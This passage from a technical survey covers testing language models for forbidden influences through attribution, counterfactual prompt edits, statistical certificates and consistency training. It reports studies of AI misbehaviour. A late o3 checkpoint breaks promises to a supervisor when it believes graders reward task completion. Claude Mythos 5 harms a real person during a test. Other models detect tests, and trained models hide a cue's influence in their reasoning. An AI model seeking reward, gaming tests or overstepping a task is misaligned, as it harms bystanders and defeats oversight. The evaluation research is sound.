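More recent methods avoid the theorem by giving up one of its conditions. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) replaces the global baseline with small random changes around the input. It scores each feature by how much fixing that feature reduces the variance of the output under these changes, averaged over all orders of fixing the features, as in SHAP. The model's behavior far from the input can no longer alter the scores. They aren't complete in the theorem's sense, because they add up to a variance rather than a difference in output.

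For our applicant, this gives the cue a non-zero score in both A and C. It still misses the trigger in B, which is more than five standard deviations away if the random changes have a tenth of the cue's usual variance. A score of zero also doesn't prove that the output is locally independent of the feature. The method fixes features at one person's values, which can raise or lower the variance, so contributions can still cancel.

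Taimeskhanov and Garreau drop completeness and keep linearity. They define scores for functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build up other models from these functions. In their simplest version, a feature's score is the average output with that feature held at its actual value, so an unused feature doesn't score zero. In A, for example, the wording scores 0.55. The tester has to check how the score varies with the feature's value. Like the first-order Sobol index, this version misses effects that occur only through interactions. In C, for example, the cue's score is 0.5 at every value.

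### Sobol attribution

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) adapts the total Sobol index to a single image. The method divides the image into an 11 by 11 grid and gives each of the 121 regions a random number between 0 and 1. A region with the number 1 keeps its original pixels, a region with 0 takes a baseline colour such as grey, and numbers in between produce a blend. A region's score is the total index of its number, estimated with Jansen's formula. With 32 rows in each matrix, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the model and doesn't require access to its weights.

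The method avoids two of the problems above, because a total index includes interactions and its squared changes can't cancel.

But a score of zero reflects the model's behavior only on blends of this image with the baseline. If we apply the method to our applicant with a baseline of zero, the cue ranges from 0 to 0.5. Its score is 0.005 in A and 0.13 in C, but exactly 0 in B, because the cue never gets near the trigger. For the same reason, a blank corner of an image can get a score of zero even if placing a certain patch there would change the classification.

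The scores have no sign, so Fel and colleagues also tried giving each region's score the sign of the change that occurs when only that region is hidden. To evaluate the methods, they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. Integrated Gradients did better than the unsigned method on three of four image networks. On the fourth, the unsigned method did slightly better, with 0.121 against 0.123 (lower is better, and removing pixels at random gives 0.235).

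For text, the method removes words instead of fading them. On film reviews, deleting one word at a time gave better scores than either version of the method, apparently because the random masks removed half the words on average and often destroyed the evidence for the classification. The difference disappeared when the masks removed far fewer words.

### Correlated features

Like the total Sobol index, a SHAP score can miss proxies. In an example from *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a linear model uses only the input x₁, and the protected attribute equals x₁². The attribute's SHAP score is zero for everyone, but people with different attribute values still get different outputs.

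Correlation also makes rankings unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear, no method can rank them all both faithfully for each model and stably under retraining. Retraining with a new random seed can produce a model that relies on income instead of the debt-to-income ratio, and a faithful ranking then has to change. They found instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The averaged scores describe the training procedure, but a certificate has to cover the one model in use, and the unstable ranking may be right for that model.

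### Planted features

Researchers can test attribution against a known answer by planting a misleading feature in the training data. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a class-specific coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images. As the share rises, the classifiers rely more on the block and less on the objects. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) similarly adds a patch that makes the model mistake ships for dogs. As the patch becomes more common in training, a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels falls inside it, so the method tracks the shortcut.

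The researchers in that test knew where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) covers users who don't know what the planted signal is. Attribution was ineffective for them, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. It could also make a model appear to rely on a signal when it didn't. Such false positives are compatible with the rule that unused features get a score of zero, because an image model uses nearly every pixel a little. A non-zero score for the pixels under a watermark shows that the model uses those pixels, but not that it recognises the watermark.

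*Feature salience* (2026) raises a similar objection to a well-known 2019 result, which many people took to show that attribution reveals what a model has learned. Researchers saw a photographer's watermark highlighted in the attribution map of a classifier for horses and cars, and then found that the watermark was more common in one class. The paper argues that attribution methods respond to how visually prominent a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task. The watermark might therefore have stood out in the map even if it had been equally common in both classes.

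Comparing the model with a clean one helps separate these explanations. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares the attributions of models trained with and without a spurious signal, and its results suggest that some methods can detect signals unknown to the user. In practice, a clean model is hard to get. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that attribution helped real users find biases in simple cases but was of little use in complex ones. The thesis also presents EVA, an attribution method that uses verified bounds on the output instead of samples.

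*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes earlier experiments on text classifiers with planted words, in which each attribution method worked for some shortcuts but not others and was very sensitive to its settings.

### Attribution in language models

With language models, the features are usually the tokens or sentences of the prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a token by how much it raises the probability of the model's response, compared with a calculation that leaves out the token's information. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) covers models with up to 32 billion parameters and tests its scores by replacing token embeddings with zeros. Replacing those of the highest-scoring tokens should sharply reduce the probability of the correct next token, and replacing all the others instead should leave it about the same.

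When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a cue can affect an early step that then affects the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) therefore traces influence through the model's intermediate text as well as directly from the prompt. The researchers deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how fast the probability of the output fell. On two sets of questions, the attribution graphs did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average.

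Attribution methods can also favour certain words and positions for reasons unrelated to the task. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) studied classifiers that detect statements about causes. When a text contained no such statement, the methods gave more weight to punctuation and function words such as "the".

Deletion tests can show that high-scoring tokens matter, but certifying that a decision doesn't depend on a forbidden input requires evidence about the low-scoring ones. Removing a hint or setting its embedding to zero is also different from replacing it with another hint. Tokens that aren't in the prompt get no score, so if a model follows wrong suggestions only from users who say they are experts, attribution on a prompt without that claim can't reveal the problem.

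Another approach is to ask the model. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has the model end its answer with a list of the pieces of outside information it relied on, then compares the list with each piece's measured influence. Leaving out a piece that had influence is an omission, and listing one that had none is a false attribution. For a forbidden cue, an omission is the more dangerous error because it hides a violation.

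Attribution is most useful for deciding what to test. If an agent has read 2,000 sentences, deleting them one at a time takes 2,000 runs, while a single gradient calculation scores them all with about as much compute as a few runs. A tester can then edit the 20 highest-scoring sentences and see whether the probability of the agent's next action changes. If it does, that is evidence that the action depends on the edited sentences, even if the scores are unreliable.

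## Testing language models with edited prompts

Counterfactual edits test a requirement on behaviour directly. The tester changes one feature of a prompt, keeps the rest the same, and compares the model's outputs on the two versions. If the feature is a forbidden input, the outputs should match. Each comparison takes two runs and doesn't require the weights, so the method works on models that are too large to verify or whose weights are private.

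The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of prompts for which the edit changes the model's answer. It ignores smaller changes. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same and the flip rate doesn't register it. When the tester can see the probabilities P and Q that the model gives to the possible answers before and after the edit, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is more informative:

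JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. For the change from 0.95 to 0.85, it is about 0.02.

### Every edit also changes the wording

Suppose a tester changes "male" to "female" in a medical question and the model's answer changes. The reason may be the patient's gender or just the new wording, since many models change some of their answers whenever the wording changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that an edit always changes both the feature and the text that expresses it, so we can't tell from a changed answer alone which of them mattered.

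They propose comparing each edit with a baseline. For every edited prompt, another model paraphrases the original, changing about the same share of its tokens but not its meaning. In one experiment they used 919 questions from MedQA, a medical exam, leaving out those in which gender is clinically relevant. Two versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered them:

| Model size | Answers that flip when gender changes | Answers that flip after a paraphrase | p-value |
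|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrases. For the smaller model, there is no good evidence that gender matters more than wording. For the larger one, gender seems to have a small effect beyond that of wording.

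The paraphrases have to change about as much text as the edits do, because larger rewrites change more decisions. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about whether a patient could stay at home in 6% of cases when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in the patient's description, and in 14% when they changed 60%. A paraphrase that changes more text than the edit could therefore hide a real effect, and one that changes less could make an ordinary edit look important.

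Yang and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had found that language models' treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care, two Llama models and five measures of change. They edited the descriptions in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", or adding colourful language such as exclamations. Of the resulting 120 tests, only 5 were significant after correction for the number of tests, all involving colourful language and the smaller model.

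In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output significantly more than the model's own randomness did across reruns of the same prompt. But 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effect of a paraphrase.

A method that finds so few effects might be too weak to detect them. To check, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after a paraphrase. So the method detects strong effects, but it could miss weak ones. In the MedQA experiment, the p-value for the smaller model implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so gender swaps could plausibly cause up to 3 points more flips than paraphrases. Some paraphrases may also change the medical meaning slightly,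 which would raise the baseline flip rate and make a real effect harder to detect.

### Special sensitivity and broken rules

The baseline shows whether a model is more sensitive to gender than to wording. It doesn't test whether the model follows a rule that gender must not change the answer. A model breaks that rule if it gives a man and a woman with the same record different diagnoses, even if a paraphrase would also have changed the diagnosis. In the MedQA experiment, the smaller model may have broken the rule on as many as 137 of the 919 questions. Some of those answers could have changed because of randomness in the model, and rerunning the original prompts would show how many.

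Function C has the same problem in a simple form. Replacing the cue with another random value changes the output by 0.167 on average, and replacing the wording changes it by exactly as much. A comparison with the baseline would therefore not flag the cue, although replacing it changes the output by more than 0.1 in 53% of random pairs. In A and B the wording has no effect, so with a large enough sample the same comparison would flag the cue in both, even though its average effect in B is only 0.002.

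The baseline is more useful for choosing a remedy. If swapping gender in a prompt changes the answer about as often as paraphrasing does, the developer should probably make the model less sensitive to wording in general. Training it on gender swaps alone might leave it just as sensitive to most other wording changes.

A model can also be biased even when gender swaps and paraphrases flip its decisions at the same rate. Suppose paraphrases flip 14% of referral decisions, half from "refer" to "don't refer" and half the other way. Suppose gender swaps also flip 14%, but in every one of those cases the model refers the man and not the woman. The model then refers women 14 percentage points less often than men with identical records.

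To detect a bias in one direction, Yang and colleagues give each gender swap a sign d, which is 1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. They fit the change in the model's log-odds to βd, so β is the average effect of making someone female. They applied this to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking Qwen3 32B which profession each person had. Making a person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average (β ≈ −0.5).

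A shift of that size would lower a probability of 50% to 38%. But the model was nearly certain about most of the biographies, so gender swaps changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The model clearly fails a requirement that the log-odds move by at most 0.1, but it might pass one that allows a small share of decisions to change.

### Changing beliefs instead of prompts

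Some features are hard to edit convincingly in a prompt. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader to reward. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs, especially in training. If the prompt describes what the grader prefers, a capable model may disbelieve the description or recognise it as a test.

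In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) edit the model's beliefs instead of its prompt. They train it further on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat a false claim as true. Changing one belief is not enough to show reward-seeking, because a model that learns that graders reward a certain style of code and starts to use it may have inferred that users like that style too.

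They therefore train two copies of the model on opposite claims. One copy learns that graders prefer style f and users prefer the alternative, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when graders prefer f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and graders don't)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers also put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership, and compared pairs that didn't involve the grader, such as users against a fictional EU law. These last pairs serve much the same purpose as paraphrases, because they show how far the model shifts when it is told about any two opposed preferences.

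They tested several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On neutral questions of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

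| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Someone who tested it only when it believed that graders reward honesty would have seen it keep its promises 91% of the time.

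To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please.

But the gap depends on the difference between the grader's influence and the users', because both preferences reverse between the two copies. Suppose the log-odds of using style f are ag + bu, where g is 1 if the grader prefers f and −1 if not, and u is defined the same way for users. The log-odds are a − b in the first copy and b − a in the second, so the gap in log-odds is 2(a − b). A model that gave the grader and users equal weight would have a gap of zero, however strongly the grader influenced it.

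A fully crossed design, like those for prompt features, would solve this by adding copies in which both parties prefer the same style. The tester could then compare two copies that differ only in the grader's preference. The results would still apply to the retrained copies rather than the original model. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

### A response that should have been there

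Edited prompts can also reveal that a model doesn't respond to a required input. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated and took harmful actions against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

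In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation to find out whether this mistake explained the model's conduct. The model continued its task from a summary of earlier work, and they edited this summary to add up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. The fact that the target was real is a required input, because it ought to stop the model.

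Even with all 16 edits adding information, the model took the harmful action in every run. Yet after only about four edits, most of its answers to a separate question described that action as harmful and outside the scope of its task.

When an edit doesn't change a model's actions, the model may have overlooked it. The separate questions rule that out here, because the same edits changed the model's answers. The model could evidently use the information, but its actions didn't change accordingly. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that the model responded properly to the fact that the person was real.

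An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack had more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models in the replay also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person.

In a wider set of simulated scenarios, newer Anthropic models behaved much better, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. If it comes mainly from recognition, the models are responding to signs of a test, which OpenAI's Model Spec treats as a forbidden input.

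### Certificates from random prompts

The studies above describe prompts that the researchers chose. To make a claim about prompts that nobody has tried, a tester needs to draw them at random from a defined distribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Define the distribution, for example by choosing a question at random from one list and a hint from another.
2. Draw n prompts independently. If the requirement concerns a forbidden input, each draw must be a pair of prompts.
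3. Run the model and count the failures, k. A failure might be a pair whose answer probabilities differ by more than the tolerance.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate.

The Clopper–Pearson method is the standard way to do the last step. Its upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ (n choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

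If none of 1,000 draws fails, the earlier calculation for random pairs applies and gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. One failure raises the limit to 0.47%, and ten raise it to 1.7%.

A tester can also calculate a lower limit, the failure rate below which k or more failures would be improbable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-sided version, which divides the 5% between the two limits. With no failures in 1,000 draws, the upper limit is then 0.37% instead of 0.3%. The interval is wide when there are few draws. For the 3 harmful runs out of 25 in the AISI experiment, it is 2.5% to 31%.

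Suppose we test functions A, B and C on 1,000 random pairs each, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a confidence level of 95%. A never fails, so we can certify a failure rate below 0.3%. C fails about 530 times, so we can certify a failure rate of at least about 50%. B fails 3.6 times on average, and four failures give an upper limit of 0.9%. But about 3% of the time B doesn't fail at all, and we would then certify a limit of 0.3% although its true rate is 0.36%, an error that the 95% confidence level allows for.

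*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for defining prompt distributions. The tester describes possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be questions and whose edges might connect related questions. The program draws random pieces of the graph, turns them into prompts and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval from the results. Some of the same researchers published certificates for counterfactual fairness in 2024. Those certificates covered prompts with random jailbreaks, pieces of text intended to get round a model's safety training.

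Chaudhary and colleagues argue that certificates for language models have to be statistical. They point out that verifying large networks takes a lot of computation and gives loose bounds, and that many companies don't release their models' weights. They also think some failures are inevitable among so many possible prompts. If so, a claim that a model behaves correctly on every prompt would be false.

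Their main results prove minimum failure rates rather than safety. Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave incorrect or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in scenarios with right turns in the rain. The language model Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when prompts were drawn from an adversarial distribution. For the second result, they sampled prompts at random and used a verifier to bound the probability of a leak over all the model's possible responses to each prompt, so they didn't have to judge a prompt by a single random response.

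Draws that aren't independent can undermine a certificate, and so can a poor choice of what to certify. Suppose a tester writes ten hints and combines each with 100 questions to make 1,000 prompts. If some hints always cause a failure and others never do, the prompts provide only ten independent draws, and a test without failures shows only that fewer than 26% of such hints cause one.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 0.4%. Each has a 1.8% chance of getting through 1,000 draws without a failure, so there is a 31% chance that at least one will. The developer could then wrongly certify that this version fails at most 0.3% of the time. Drawing new prompts to certify the chosen version prevents this error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies how many attacks a screening model misses. It uses one set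 of data to generate candidate instructions for that model, a second to certify and choose among them, and a third to evaluate the final choice.

Counting failures also ignores their size. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, limit the size of the change that random typos or changes of format can cause. For one prompt, let C be the size of the average change in output and V its variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the change is less than

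C + √(V/φ)

with probability at least 1 − φ. For example, if typos lower the log-odds of the right answer by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, then at least 95% of random typos change the log-odds by less than 0.65.

Zhou and colleagues reduce C by subtracting a constant from the model's output. If the subtraction removed the average change completely, the limit in the example would fall to 0.45. A single constant works best when random changes shift the output by a similar amount for every prompt.

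### Rare responses to a single prompt

Nazeri and colleagues study how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a fixed prompt, where the only randomness is in the model's choice of words. When harmful responses are rare, a sample will often contain none, and the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on their probability is then zero. This happened in one of their examples, although the same model gave four harmful responses to the same prompt at a higher temperature.

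Their alternative is to search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The search explores a tree of partial responses. It chooses which branches to try first using a direction in the model's internal activations associated with harmful text. When a classifier labels a partial response harmful, the search counts all continuations of that response as harmful and adds the partial response's full probability to the total.

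The total is a guaranteed lower limit on the chance of a response the classifier labels harmful, since unexplored branches can only add to it. The limit holds even if the search explores the wrong branches, because the probabilities come from the original model.

For example, suppose a harmful response begins with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.001, 0.05 and 0.02. Their product is one in a million, so a tester would need about 3 million random responses for a 95% chance of seeing this opening at least once. If the search finds these tokens, the tester can calculate the opening's probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

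A small lower limit from this method doesn't show that the model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful responses. Subtracting the total probability of harmless responses from one would instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm. That is feasible when the output is a multiple-choice answer or a choice among a few actions, but a long text has far too many harmless versions to add up.

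### When somebody chooses the prompts

A failure rate of 0.3% may be too high even for prompts drawn in the same way as the tester's sample. A model that receives a million such prompts a day could fail on 3,000 of them. An attacker could also look for a failure by drawing prompts at random from the same distribution. At a failure rate of 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one failure 95% of the time, and the attacker could then reuse the prompt that caused it.

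Attackers can usually do better than drawing at random. In function B, for example, they can set the cue to 1, no matter how low the certified failure rate is.

A certificate gives some protection against an attacker who can make no prompt more than R times as likely as it was in the tester's distribution. The failure rate is then at most R times the certified limit, so for R = 10, a limit of 0.3% becomes 3%. But an attacker who can send the same prompt every time may make that prompt billions of times as likely, which raises the limit above 100%.

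Including attacks in the distribution helps only with attacks that resemble them. If Qwen3 4B had revealed no email information in the test by Chaudhary and colleagues, the result would have covered their adversarial prompts but not a new kind of attack. The certificate for screening models has the same limitation. It assumes that the malicious examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but attackers who discover what a screening model misses will change the distribution by sending more of it.

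The distribution can also change without an attacker, if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. In simulated scenarios by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A failure rate measured in such runs may not apply to real use, however many runs there are. A tester can treat the signs of a test as a forbidden input and edit them too, but only after identifying which signs the model responds to.

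## Training a model to ignore a cue

If edited prompts show that a cue changes a model's answers, the developer can try to train the dependence away. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to a prompt with the cue as it responds to the same prompt without it. The training target is the model's own behaviour on the prompt without the cue, so nobody has to write ideal answers or label correct ones. The resulting model comes with no proof that it ignores the cue, unlike networks that a solver has certified as fair, so testers have to find out what it learned.

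### Four things to match

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and co-authors introduced in 2024, trains a model to produce the same output tokens with or without the cue. It records the model's response y to the clean prompt, then minimises −log P(y | cued prompt).

Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains a model to match its internal activations on the cued prompt to those of the original model on the clean prompt. It minimises the squared distance between the two sets of activations at each layer and token, comparing only the tokens after the cue, where the two prompts have the same text.

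*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes AttCT, a method that matches attention patterns instead. For each attention head, AttCT minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights with and without the cue.

The fourth variant, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), comes from Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*. It samples many responses to each prompt and compares how often the model gives the suggested answer. Let p be this rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it. A response to the cued prompt earns the reward

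−(p − p₀)(T − p)

where T is 1 if the response gives the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If p is 0.4 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that follows the suggestion earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response earns +0.14. Training therefore lowers p until the two rates match, at which point all the rewards are zero.

RMCT rewards only the model's final answer, not any reasoning it writes first. BCT trains the model on responses to the clean prompt, which never mention the cue, so it also trains the model not to mention it. Imran and colleagues found that when adding the cue switched a model's answer to the suggested one, the models mentioned the cue far less often after BCT. A person reading the reasoning would therefore be less likely to notice the cue's influence. RMCT mostly avoided this problem, although one of the two models mentioned the trained cue less often. RMCT worked with 64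 training questions, while BCT needed about 2,000, but RMCT sampled 256 responses per question, or about 16,400 in all.

### What the training achieves

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained separate versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy and against jailbreaks. The first two rows of the table below cover sycophancy, and the rest cover jailbreaks.

| Measure | Before | After BCT | After ACT |
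|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user's wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |
| Complies with jailbreaks, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Complies with jailbreaks, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Answers harmless requests, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Answers harmless requests, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The sycophancy gains are small partly because the model already resisted most suggestions. Gemma 3 27B's resistance rose from 68% to about 80% with either method. On jailbreaks, BCT was much more effective than ACT, but it left the model refusing about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, because the harmless requests in both tests were written to look harmful.

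Using the model's own responses as targets helps preserve its accuracy. Training Gemini on responses from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead reduced its MMLU accuracy to 66.4%. Using the model's own responses also lets developers who change their guidelines generate new targets from the updated model rather than rewrite a data set.

Gautam and colleagues compared ACT, AttCT and BCT on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Before training, suggesting an answer to an MMLU question made the models choose it 35 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 0.4 points after ACT, 3 points after AttCT, and still 32 points after BCT. On another sycophancy test, where a score of 50% means no sycophancy, the average score fell only from 90% to 80% with ACT and to 84% with AttCT.

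The jailbreak results for BCT also differ between the two studies. For Gemma 3 27B on ClearHarm, Irpan and colleagues reduced compliance from 76% to 11%, while Gautam and colleagues measured 49% before training and 51% after. The two teams used different jailbreaks and training settings, so a developer can't assume that a published result will carry over to their own setup. AttCT halved compliance for Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3 4B.

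### Correct cues lose their influence too

These tests measure sycophancy by suggesting a particular answer, but they don't check what happens when the suggestion is right. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained all four variants on the same 1,213 questions, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was correct in 239 cases. The researchers wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

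Training weakened the effect of the trained cue. Before training, a wrong suggestion switched Gemma to the suggested answer on 49% of the questions it answered correctly on its own, and Llama on 56%. After training, the rates were 9–26% for Gemma and 4–35% for Llama, with RMCT lowest on both. For five kinds of cue absent from training, the reductions were smaller, and BCT produced none on Llama. For BCT, Gupta and colleagues used learning rates 10 to 100 times those in the configuration files they took from the AttCT study, which may help explain BCT's weak results there.

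Selectivity means following a cue when it is right and resisting it when it is wrong. To test this, they took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. The table shows the share of suggestions each model followed.

| Model and method | Correct cue, before → after | Wrong cue, before → after |
|---|---|---|
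| Gemma, BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma, ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% |
| Llama, BCT | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama, ACT | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama, AttCT | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| Llama, RMCT | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Training reduced the influence of correct and wrong cues by about the same amount. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had predicted that every method would make the models follow correct cues less, and this held in every training run. The problem may also affect larger models. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Tang and Khanna on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. After training with a target equivalent to BCT's, these models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

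### Why the objective rewards ignoring the cue

Consistency training uses the model's output without the cue as the target, so the loss is lowest when the cue has no effect. The loss has no term for whether the cue is right. Suppose a model's output is e + βc, which is function A when β is 0.1. If c = 0 in the clean prompt and the cue is uniform, the average squared difference between the two outputs is β²/3. This is smallest at β = 0, no matter how often the cue is right.

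The loss can even penalise a sensible response to evidence. Suppose a question has two options and the model gives option A a probability of 0.4. A user who is right 80% of the time then suggests A. By Bayes' rule the probability should rise to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

BCT would train the model to go back to 0.4. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the cue was correct on 239 questions. The target disagreed with the cue on 144 of these for Gemma and 114 for Llama. On those questions, BCT trained the model to give a wrong answer when the user had suggested the right one.

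The training data gave the models little reason to rely on the cue, which was right 20% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess among four options. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried targets that depended on whether the cue was correct. One version corrected the target whenever the cue was right and the model was wrong, and dropped questions where both were wrong. On Gemma this weakened the whole effect, and correct cues still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones.

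RMCT can also reach zero loss with a model that always answers D, because that model gives the suggested answer equally often with and without the cue. At five of the seven learning rates tried on Gemma, RMCT produced models that responded to at least 95% of clean prompts in the same way. The researchers excluded these models, but the one they kept still answered D on 54% of clean test questions. Some of its apparent resistance to cues comes from this preference for D.

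### Discernment and deafness

A test that gives only wrong cues can't distinguish a model that recognises bad suggestions from one that ignores every suggestion. Suppose each model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. If a tester suggests a wrong answer on each of those 70, both models keep all 70 correct answers. If the tester suggests the correct answer on the other 30, the first model could get up to 30 more right, while the second gets none of them right. As with the constant model, testing only for forbidden influence misses this difference.

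If the requirement is that a user's bare opinion must not affect the answer, however, a model that ignores even correct opinions satisfies it. But people often give opinions and evidence together. If a user writes "I think it's B, because the patient is allergic to penicillin", the opinion may be forbidden, but the allergy is a required input. The tester should vary the two separately and require a minimum response to the allergy. If opinions are permitted because some users are experts, the requirement also has to specify how much weight their expertise should get.

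### Moving the cue

Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question. They then moved the cue and measured, at each position, how much the training had reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

| Model and method | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, BCT | 95% | 89% | 40% | 18% |
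| Gemma, ACT | 92% | 79% | 13% | 9% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91% | 78% | 6% | 3% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92% | 92% | 54% | 38% |
| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

The negative numbers mean that Llama followed late cues more after BCT than before. RMCT's effect on Llama varied least with the cue's position. Gemma's RMCT figures for cues after the options come mostly from the preference for D, and a stricter count lowers them to 18% and 10%. Late cues had more influence before training, but the pattern holds even among cues of similar initial strength, where ACT on Llama removed 82% of the effect for cues before the options and 17% for cues after them.

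Function C shows how a correction can backfire in this way. Let w = 1 stand for an early cue and w = 0 for a late one. With an early cue, the output is e + (c − 1/2), so subtracting c − 1/2 removes the cue's effect. If training on early cues teaches the model to subtract this amount from every output, the output with a late cue changes from e − (c − 1/2) to e − 2(c − 1/2), which doubles the cue's effect.

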